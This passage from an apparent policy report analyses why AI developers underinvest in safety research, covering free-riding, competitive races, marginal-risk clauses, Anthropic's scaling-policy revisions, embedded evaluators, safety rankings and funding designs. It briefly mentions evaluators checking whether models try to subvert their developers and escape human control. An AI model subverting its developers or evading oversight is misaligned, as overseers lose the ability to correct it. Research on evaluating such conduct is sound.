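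The order in which companies decide can also lower the total. In the total-effort case, if A can commit to doing no research before B decides, B does 4 units for its own sake. A then gains 13.9, more than the 13.0 it would gain by doing 10 units itself, and the total falls to 4. With these formulas, A prefers to do this whenever its stake is less than about 2.7 times B's. Varian finds more generally that sequential decisions never give more protection than simultaneous ones in this case, and that the company with less to gain should decide first. A developer that closes a large safety team makes something like this commitment, because it would struggle to rebuild the team quickly. Its competitors might then do more research, but probably less than the team would have done.

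Free-riding can also leave the research to the company with higher costs. Suppose B can do research at half of A's cost, perhaps because it has more computing power. B would still want only 8 units, so A would do all 10 and B would do none, even though the same research would cost half as much if B did it. Google has far more computing power than Anthropic, so some experiments may well cost Google less, but it does them only if it wants the results enough.

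A developer's safety work also spills over to the companies that build on its model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the developer does some safety training and its business customers add more with their own data. Each customer's accident costs fall as the combined amount rises, so the same work by the developer helps every customer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models minimum safety levels for a general-purpose developer and for the specialists that adapt its technology. The developer invests first and the specialists respond. As the title indicates, minimum levels that are too weak can make matters worse. This fits the best-effort example, where making one company do a moderate amount leads the other to stop.

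### Duplicated work and independent work

A fall in the total from 14 units to 10 may not reduce what the companies know. If B's 4 units would only have repeated A's first 4, the companies knew 10 units' worth of things between them before they shared, and they know the same afterwards. They have saved the effort of discovering some of it twice. B's researchers can then work on a subject that nobody has covered, in which case B is specialising and the total does not fall.

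Duplication matters less in research than in most spending, however, because researchers do not know in advance what will work. Suppose each new approach to detecting deception has an independent 30 percent chance of success. If two companies try different approaches, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one works. If the second company waits for the first and copies it, the chance stays at 30 percent. The models above do not capture this benefit because they treat research as a quantity rather than as separate attempts.

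Repeating a test has a similar value. If a test misses a dangerous ability one time in five, and two companies design their tests independently, both will miss it one time in 25. If the whole industry uses the same test, the chance of a miss is still one in five, and every company will make the same mistake about similar models. Real tests are less independent, because their designers have read the same papers and often trained in the same programmes. Still, people who examine a borrowed test closely can find its faults, as xAI's staff did with MASK. A company that has cut its safety staff because good tests are free is less likely to find them.

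Independent work protects against shared mistakes only when each group has a reason to do it properly. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people who can each do a critical task may make a system less reliable, because each leaves the effort to the others. If two developers test the same model and each assumes the other is being thorough, they may catch fewer problems than one developer that knows it is the only one testing.

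Neither company in the examples counts harm to other people. Suppose the public gains 20·ln(*R*) from the research in the first example. The best total for everyone is then 34 units. A and B do 10 units when they decide separately and 14 when they decide together, so free-riding between them accounts for only 4 units of the 24-unit shortfall.

The public may still gain from sharing, even when total research falls. If half of the public's risk comes from each company's models, the protection of both matters. Before the companies share, A has 10 units of protection and B has 4. Afterwards both have 10, although the industry does less research. The drop in research therefore harms the public only if the lost research would have discovered something that the remaining research does not.

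### Whether better safety methods lead to more risk-taking

Some researchers argue that safety research can fail to reduce risk, even if every developer uses it. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, introduces a tool for exploring this argument. In its scenario, a breakthrough lets developers align many, though not all, AI systems with fairly little loss of performance, and every company and government learns how to use it. Because the breakthrough makes systems safer, developers may then build and release more powerful ones, until the new systems are as dangerous as the old ones were.

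Suppose a model carries a 10 percent risk of a serious accident, and the risk rises in proportion to its capability. A new method halves the risk at any given level of capability. If the developer changes nothing else, the risk falls to 5 percent. If it also makes the model 50 percent more capable, the risk is 7.5 percent, and if it doubles the capability, the risk is back at 10 percent. The method therefore increases risk only if the developer responds by more than doubling the model's capability.

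Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors developed the model behind the tool in 2022. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes from it only that technical research may not be enough on its own. The announcement calls safety research plausibly extremely important and says more of it can reduce risk in at least three other ways. The model shows that developers could cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but it does not predict that they will.

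The effect of competition on safety depends on how much performance a developer must give up to be safe. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers racing to build a new system. Even close competitors keep safety high when they give up little performance for it. But when they must give up a lot, which the paper describes as more likely, subsidies that bring their capabilities closer together lead them to cut corners. The same reasoning applies to published research. A method such as RLHF, which also makes an AI system more useful, can help a lagging developer catch up and so intensify the race. Publishing a method that only reduces the performance lost to safety is less worrying in this model, because it weakens the trade-off.

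A developer that cares about both safety and performance would probably use a gain in one to get more of the other. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that is in a hurry but reasonable and weighs the two against each other. It notes that capability research can increase such a developer's safety budget, since extra usefulness is worth less to a company that already has plenty. By the same logic, safety research should lead to some extra capability, but seldom enough to cancel the whole safety benefit. This fits Gan's calibrated scenario, in which racing cancels only part of the safety gain. Redwood Research also warns that the usefulness lost to a safety measure may explain less than half of whether a company can get it accepted, so a model of this trade-off leaves out a good deal.

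Another version of the argument, debated in 2026, depends on only some developers using the research. When researchers show that a new safeguard is necessary, cautious developers adopt it and slow down. Reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead, then attract more investment and use their stronger models to improve faster still. Eventually the leading developer is more reckless than it would have been if nobody had discovered the safeguard. Proponents want more money to go to advocacy and regulation, so that the safeguards bind every developer.

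The argument is plausible for research that identifies new precautions, such as a long series of tests before release. The opposite applies to research that makes existing precautions cheaper. When Anthropic cut the running cost of its constitutional classifiers, it reduced its disadvantage against competitors that didn't use such filters and made the filters more attractive to them.

The claim that caution makes a developer fall behind is the least certain part of the argument. Testing takes time and computing power, and a cautious developer can lose contracts, as Anthropic lost one with the Pentagon. But safety work can also attract customers, and the three companies that publish the most safety research still build leading models. Their early start may explain their success, so it doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that any penalty for caution has been small enough to survive.

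Defenders of safety research also reply that it draws attention to specific dangers, which regulators need to know about to require precautions from reckless developers. Cutting research to pay for advocacy could therefore leave advocates with less evidence. The disagreement is partly about timing. Research may widen the gap between cautious and reckless developers if it is done long before any regulation, but it would narrow the gap if regulators soon required all developers to apply it.

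### Whether anyone has measured crowding out

Nobody has published a measurement of crowding out among AI developers. The models show how it could happen, but they predict its size only under given assumptions. The laboratory experiments suggest that crowding out is more likely to be partial than complete. However, they involved individuals and small sums, so they provide little evidence of its size among a handful of companies that compete for staff, customers and computing power.

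The available data could not support a good estimate. The Future of Life Institute's count gives only 27 annual figures for complete years, many of them zero. Companies also respond to the same events. A new law or a widely reported accident might lead all of them to do more safety research at once. Their totals would then rise together, and a simple comparison would show no crowding out, even though each company might have done still more if it could not rely on the others.

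A better test would use a change in one company's output that is unrelated to its competitors' plans. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers comes close. If competitors had been relying on those papers, they should have started more of their own work on the same subjects once the embargo began. But most of the embargoed papers were probably not about safety, and outsiders don't know which ones they were.

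The release of a free tool, such as Anthropic's Petri, could provide another test. If Meta had been building its own automated auditor and dropped it when Petri appeared, Petri would have crowded out that work, though dropping it might have been a sensible saving. If Meta had no such project, Petri added to what it could do. Checking this for several companies would require their staffing and computing budgets for auditing before and after the release, which none of them has published.

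## Whether competition raises or lowers safety practice

Most of the methods a developer needs to test its models and add safeguards are public, so even a company that does no safety research could follow best practice. Whether it does depends partly on its competitors. Competition pushes it to match the most careful developer if customers and recruits favour careful companies, but to match the fastest if they favour whoever releases the strongest model first.

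### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful leader can lead its competitors to improve their safety practices, which it calls a race to the top. Anthropic (2026) explained the idea in a post about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need once it crossed them. Anthropic hoped other companies would introduce similar policies.

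The argument that competition raises safety practice begins with a leading developer adopting a safety practice and staying competitive. As a result, officials trust it more, safety-minded researchers want to work there, and some customers prefer its products. Competitors then adopt the practice to gain the same benefits. Eventually the practice becomes an industry standard or a law, which also reaches developers that care little about their reputation.

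The least certain step in a race to the top is whether safer companies are rewarded. Users notice when a chatbot flatters them or makes things up, and a company whose competitor has fixed the problem will probably have to fix it too. But Askell and colleagues argue that buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system any better than they can judge aviation software. A race to the top should therefore work well for fixing everyday faults but badly for preventing rare catastrophes. Another difficulty, which Dubach raises in *Two Anthropics*, is that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier of a technology it considers dangerous. The faster it advances, the more its claim to improve safety depends on others copying it.

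Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests because its own safety policy required them. It switched on this stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. A public commitment can therefore improve a developer's own safety practice even if no other developer copies it.

### Who copied the safety policies

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". That is right for OpenAI, which published its first before the end of 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took 17 months. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025.

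The order of these dates doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. Anthropic noted at the time that more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the month of the summit, so diplomacy probably explains their timing better than rivalry does. Dubach suggests that even the similarities between Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks may partly reflect parallel work under the same regulatory pressure. But Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Both accounts could be true if governments gave companies a reason to write frameworks and the companies used Anthropic's as a template.

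The practice that spread most widely was publishing a document that links capability thresholds to safeguards. The best evidence that competitors also copied the safeguards themselves is Anthropic's statement that some of them now use filters similar to its own for biological-weapons requests. Filters add to the cost of every request, so a company that installs them has done more than one that only publishes a document. But Anthropic does not name these companies, and they may have added filters because their own tests gave worrying results. The promise to pause, which could have cost developers the most, has fared worst, and the leading developers have retreated from it.

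Anthropic also counts new laws as a success. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws also apply to companies that would never have published a framework voluntarily.

### Altman's pledge to match Anthropic

A second case gives a cleaner test because there is little doubt that one company was responding to the other. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that day.

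Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff could observe training, speak with employees, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

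OpenAI's start was less promising. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

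OpenAI signed the agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. The evaluators can see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, but only as each assessment requires. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

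In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems right, although OpenAI copied much of the substance as well as the form. OpenAI may even have chosen better evaluators than Anthropic did, because it picked organisations that specialise in examining AI models, while Anthropic picked a business partner.

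OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading developers signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to do than what Altman pledged. Competition with Anthropic led OpenAI to make a strong promise within a day, but the accord's weaker shared standard then let it claim success more easily.

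### Why competition can lower safety practice

Askell and colleagues describe the opposite mechanism. Suppose several companies are developing similar systems and the first to finish gains the most. If one shortens its safety testing to finish sooner, the others become less likely to finish first, so they have a reason to shorten theirs too. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as before but with more dangerous products. Every company would have preferred that they all keep their full tests, but none wants to be the only one that does.

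Speed also matters to drug companies, but they do not generally race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They also concede that the first company to market sometimes does worse than later entrants, which gives companies less reason to hurry in those cases. A developer with a large lead has less to gain from neglecting safety than one with a competitor close behind.

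The payoffs below, which are invented, show when being careful makes sense for a developer.

| | Competitor is careful | Competitor cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | *a* = 6 | *b* = 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | *c* = 5 | *d* = 2 |

If the developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its competitor will be careful, being careful pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

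With these numbers, being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If cutting corners against a careful competitor were worth 8 instead of 5, being careful would never be the better choice, however confident the developer was that its competitor would be careful.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality that make cooperation easier: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain when everyone is careful (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful competitor (a lower *c*), and a worse result when everyone cuts corners (a lower *d*). In the example, improving any one of the four payoffs by one point reduces the trust required from two-thirds to one-half. Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while fines for unsafe products lower *c* and *d*.

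The race-to-the-top argument is that customers, recruits and officials will raise *b* by rewarding caution. If they raise it from 0 to 3, being careful is the better choice whatever the competitor does. If the rewards are smaller, a careful developer still needs to believe that its competitors will be careful too.

That belief is easier to hold when companies can see what others are doing. Askell and colleagues expect trust to build or collapse in cycles, because each company responds to the confidence others show in it. They also expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, since each can retaliate later. Employees of rival developers seem to want outside help. In July 2026 they asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to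 many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause now and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers have written competition into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows the situation as of October 2025.

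| Developer | When the idea appeared | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, for extreme emergencies; widened in October 2024 | May lower safeguards if another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent ones, but must then press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025; reworded in September 2025 | May adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
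| Meta | February 2025 | Treats risk as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers how much a model adds to public research and tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May lower safeguards if a competitor's comparable model lacks them, but must announce it and remain more protective than the competitor |

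Google DeepMind added its provision four months after Anthropic widened its own, and OpenAI did the same two months later. These dates suggest copying about as strongly as the dates of the frameworks do, but the practice that spread here lets developers do less on safety.

The case for the clauses is reasonable, because when a dangerous model is already on the market, extra safeguards may prevent little harm and put a careful company at a disadvantage. But a developer that relies on this argument has to know that the competitor's model is equally dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not be certain whether the model had passed one of Anthropic's own thresholds. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and still less about the competitor's secret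 safeguards.

The argument also applies only to some risks. A would-be attacker may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may already use a better-known one. Two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either would alone. The number of accidents depends on how many people use a system, so if two companies weaken their protections against harmful medical advice, more people will receive it. Each additional unsafe model also adds another chance of a model escaping human control.

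Williams and colleagues describe two ways the clauses could erode safety across the industry. One is a sudden fall triggered by a single defector. Suppose three developers block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a fourth releases a comparable model that blocks 40 percent. OpenAI could then block only 41 percent and still meet its condition of remaining more protective than the competitor, although it would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Other developers could then compare themselves with OpenAI as well as with the original defector.

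The other way is gradual. Each company makes a change that adds only a little risk, and nobody tracks the total. Ten increases of 3 percent, one after another, raise the total by 34 percent. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. They describe what the clauses permit but report no case of a company using one to lower its safeguards.

### Anthropic ties its pause to competitors

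Anthropic had called its earlier policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with ones that depend on competitors. The new commitments apply to models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

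Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay such a model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with similar models can already make that argument, it will wait until its protection is at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

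These commitments do not cover the most likely result of a close race, in which several developers are level and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic argues that pausing then could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic concluded that *b*, the value of being careful alone, would be too low for the most advanced models. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

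The company gave other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to provide. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

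Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report of high risk will attract much less attention if Anthropic releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new policy's transparency measures, which include a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

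Even so, they prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. The old policy already had a marginal-risk clause, and Anthropic did not lower any safeguard then in use. But the old default was strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors had weaker ones. The default is now weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if it has a clear lead or strong evidence about its competitors. This change matters because such evidence is hard to get, so uncertainty, which used to favour caution, now favours going ahead.

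Anthropic has since softened the wording without changing the commitments. It explained that the April 2026 revision made clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover.

Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In June Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. Such rules would do more than Anthropic's example to reassure each developer that its competitors will be careful.

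### Rankings as pressure

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. If this works, low-ranked developers should improve from one edition to the next. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the grades were less encouraging than the rankings.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
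|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four companies' grades fell. Meta would have reached fourth place even if its grade had stayed at D, because xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell below that. Grades may have fallen because reviewers expected more of companies as their models grew stronger, rather than because the companies became less careful.

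The index may have encouraged Meta to publish its detailed Muse Spark reports and give outside evaluators early access, but so might new managers, business customers or the laws that now require safety frameworks. California's law also applies to xAI, so it alone cannot explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions. xAI's score was low partly because it received an F in the index's section on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-.

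xAI's more detailed model card of August 2026 appeared a month after the index, so it could be a response to the failing grade, even though it omitted loss of control.

Max Tegmark of the institute told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He said companies had shown almost no interest at first, but more than half had answered this time. The five that answered hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving reviewers more evidence.

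Rankings therefore reward visible work, whether or not it is the most useful. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other section. A developer that improved its private monitoring of dangerous requests might prevent more harm than one that published a new framework, yet receive less credit. Publishing a practice is useful in itself, because competitors can copy it and outsiders can check it. But published work can also offset weaker commitments in the rankings. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place after dropping its pause commitment, perhaps because its new risk reports counted in its favour.

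A company's safety rank depends on how it compares with its competitors, so it can stay the same when every company lowers its standards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still hold the top three places even though all three retreated from their pledges to pause.

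## Paying for safety research: spending floors, subsidies and prizes

Rankings have done little to make the lowest-ranked developers publish safety research, so some researchers have proposed using money instead. Governments could require every developer to spend a minimum amount on safety research, subsidize the research, reward results, or charge all developers and fund the research centrally.

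| Design | What triggers payment | Who pays | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Having an AI research budget | The developer | Spending on work that counts as safety |
| Tax credit or matching grant | The developer's own spending | Taxpayers or donors, in part | More spending |
| Public research fund | A successful application | Taxpayers and donors | A promising proposal |
| Prize | A result that meets a target | A sponsor | Success |
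| Purchase commitment | Delivery of a product that meets a specification | Governments or other buyers | A product that people use |
| Levy | Revenue, chips or computing power | Every developer | Whatever the fund chooses to support |

### A minimum share for safety

The best-known proposal for a spending floor is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. It cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Eligible subjects include robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias, so a company could meet part of the target with work that has little to do with large-scale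 accidents or misuse.

Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. That is far below a third, but it covers only one week at one company, and computing power is only part of a research budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to AI research, 6 percent of that research spending would be $300 million a quarter, and a third would be about $1.7 billion.

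### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the team's work on controlling highly capable models. The team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

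Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team's share of compute was 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even the team did not know how to calculate what OpenAI owed it. One source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or just 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

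The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been roughly tripling every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 total. The promised share could therefore become very small before the promise expired.

In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). This wording left out the 2023 limit, which made the promise larger, but it also widened the work that counts. Such efforts could include running the filters that check customers' messages, which is safety practice and an ordinary cost of selling the product.

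An auditor checking a promise like this would need to know the total it applies to, the amount due each year and which work counts. The auditor would also need a rule for older chips. If a company gives its safety team 20 percent of its chips, but those chips are a fifth as fast as the rest, the team gets only about 5 percent of the company's computing power.

Some of this information may become easier to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor its figures. But The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale does not disclose what the company spends on safety research. The prospectus does warn investors that the returns on that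 spending are unclear. A figure in audited accounts would be harder to adjust than one in a blog post, though accountants would still need a definition of safety research.

### How to meet a floor without doing more research

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $1 billion. It spends $50 million on work that only improves safety, $650 million on work that only improves capability, and $300 million on work that does both, such as human feedback and reducing hallucinations. It can honestly report a safety share of 5 percent or 35 percent, depending on how it counts the work that does both. If it reports 35 percent, it meets the one-third target without changing its research. Anthropic used the stricter method for its 6 percent figure, classifying work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. A company facing a legal floor would have a strong incentive to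 count such work as safety research.

A developer could also shrink the budget from which the share is calculated. It might record some capability research as product engineering, or move that research to another company in the same group.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposes a legal spending floor meant to avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capability research. Developers would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions for matters such as a model's architecture. A developer could use this share for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the developer had published the work.

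The floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would rise to perhaps 25 percent if the research proved useful. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that this 25 percent would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them, so publication would reduce the problem but not remove it.

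A developer might keep its best code and newest methods out of any experiment it had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its strongest models. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. AI Futures Project suggests an alternative, a spending floor for unpublished research, with auditors who confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models. That would protect secrets, but competitors would learn nothing from the research, and auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research.

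### Where the computing power comes from

A floor also takes computing power away from other uses. Gan models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if this split doesn't change, raising the safety share to about 15 percent by taking compute from customers lowers that chance to 58 percent. A schedule that takes the same total compute from customers, but puts more than a third of the developer's compute into safety at the start and less later, lowers it to 51 percent. Early research helps more because it makes every later model safer.

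These percentages depend on assumptions about risk, so they are useful for comparing schedules but not as forecasts. They still suggest a problem with a floor that starts at 5 percent and rises. Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding, and a slow trial at that stage would waste the most valuable period. A government would do better to finish testing the rules before then.

Whether a company should take the compute from customers or from capability research depends partly on how it already divides its compute. In Gan's baseline scenario, taking it from capability research becomes cheaper once that research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use as well as research.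 Gan therefore concludes that the accounts are evidence for slowing capability research, but don't prove that Anthropic is above the 64 percent threshold.

### Tax credits and matching grants

A subsidy lowers the price of research and leaves the amount to the company. In the earlier two-company example, Company A, which gains 10·ln(*R*), stops at 10 units of research, and Company B, which gains 4·ln(*R*), does none. When A decides how much to do, it ignores B's share of the combined benefit, which is 4/14, or 2/7. If the government pays 2/7 of A's costs, each unit costs A only 5/7, so A continues until

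10/*R* = 5/7

This gives *R* = 14, the amount the companies would choose if they decided together. The government pays 4 and gets 4 more units of research.

Much of that money goes towards the 10 units A would have done anyway. If the credit covered 2/7 of only the research above 10 units, A would still do 14, but the government would pay about 1.1 instead of 4. It is hard to know what A would have done without the credit, so a tax authority usually has to use past spending as the baseline. A company can lower that baseline by cutting its spending for a year.

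The subsidy has no effect on B, even if B can claim it too, because with 14 units available, another unit is worth about 0.29 to B and would cost it 0.71. If the government subsidised only B, it would have to pay more than 60 percent of B's costs before B did any research, and A would then stop its own work. At a subsidy rate of 5/7, B would do all 14 units and the government would pay 10, which is two and a half times what it would pay to get the same total by subsidising A, the more interested company.

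Ordinary research tax credits are of limited help because they generally cover capability research too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* lists recent proposals for tax incentives aimed specifically at AI safety and security. Like a spending floor, such a credit would encourage companies to relabel other research as safety research, but at taxpayers' expense. Some companies would also have to receive the credit as cash, because a tax reduction is worth little to a company with no profits to tax. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express's report on its prospectus.

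A matching grant can create the same incentive. Paying 2/7 of the total cost is the same as adding 40 cents to each dollar the company spends. The grant is easier to check if it matches what a company gives to outside researchers, because they can confirm receiving the money. But the company then learns only as much as it would from any other published research.

IFP, an American think tank, has proposed an incentive that would start only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. It would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the risky work into safety research or into spreading existing AI capabilities. This avoids paying for a slowdown before one is needed. But a company might expand its risky research just before the threshold to have more to move.

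### Public funds

Governments can also pay independent researchers to do safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, to which OpenAI gave $7.5 million, has more than £27 million for this and makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. These grants are substantial for a university group, but the whole fund is worth about $36 million, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in roughly eight hours.

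A public fund may also crowd out research by companies. If the government in the example spends 4 on university research that A can use, A cuts its own research from 10 units to 6 and the total stays at 10. When the government instead used the 4 to lower A's costs, the total rose to 14. A fund does better if it supports subjects that companies would not have worked on, such as multi-agent safety, on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. Applicants can also game a fund by describing work they already planned as alignment research.

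Developers' gifts may soon be much larger than public grants. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The stake would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic may seek. Anthropic said the fund might donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people, or help with AI's effects on jobs. Some of the nonprofits might do safety research, but Anthropic did not promise any money for it.

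### Prizes and purchase commitments

Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes as one way for governments to support safety research. A prize pays only for a result, so a company gains nothing by relabelling its other spending as safety research. The sponsor also doesn't have to guess which team or approach will succeed, so prizes suit problems where one good method is worth more than many mediocre ones.

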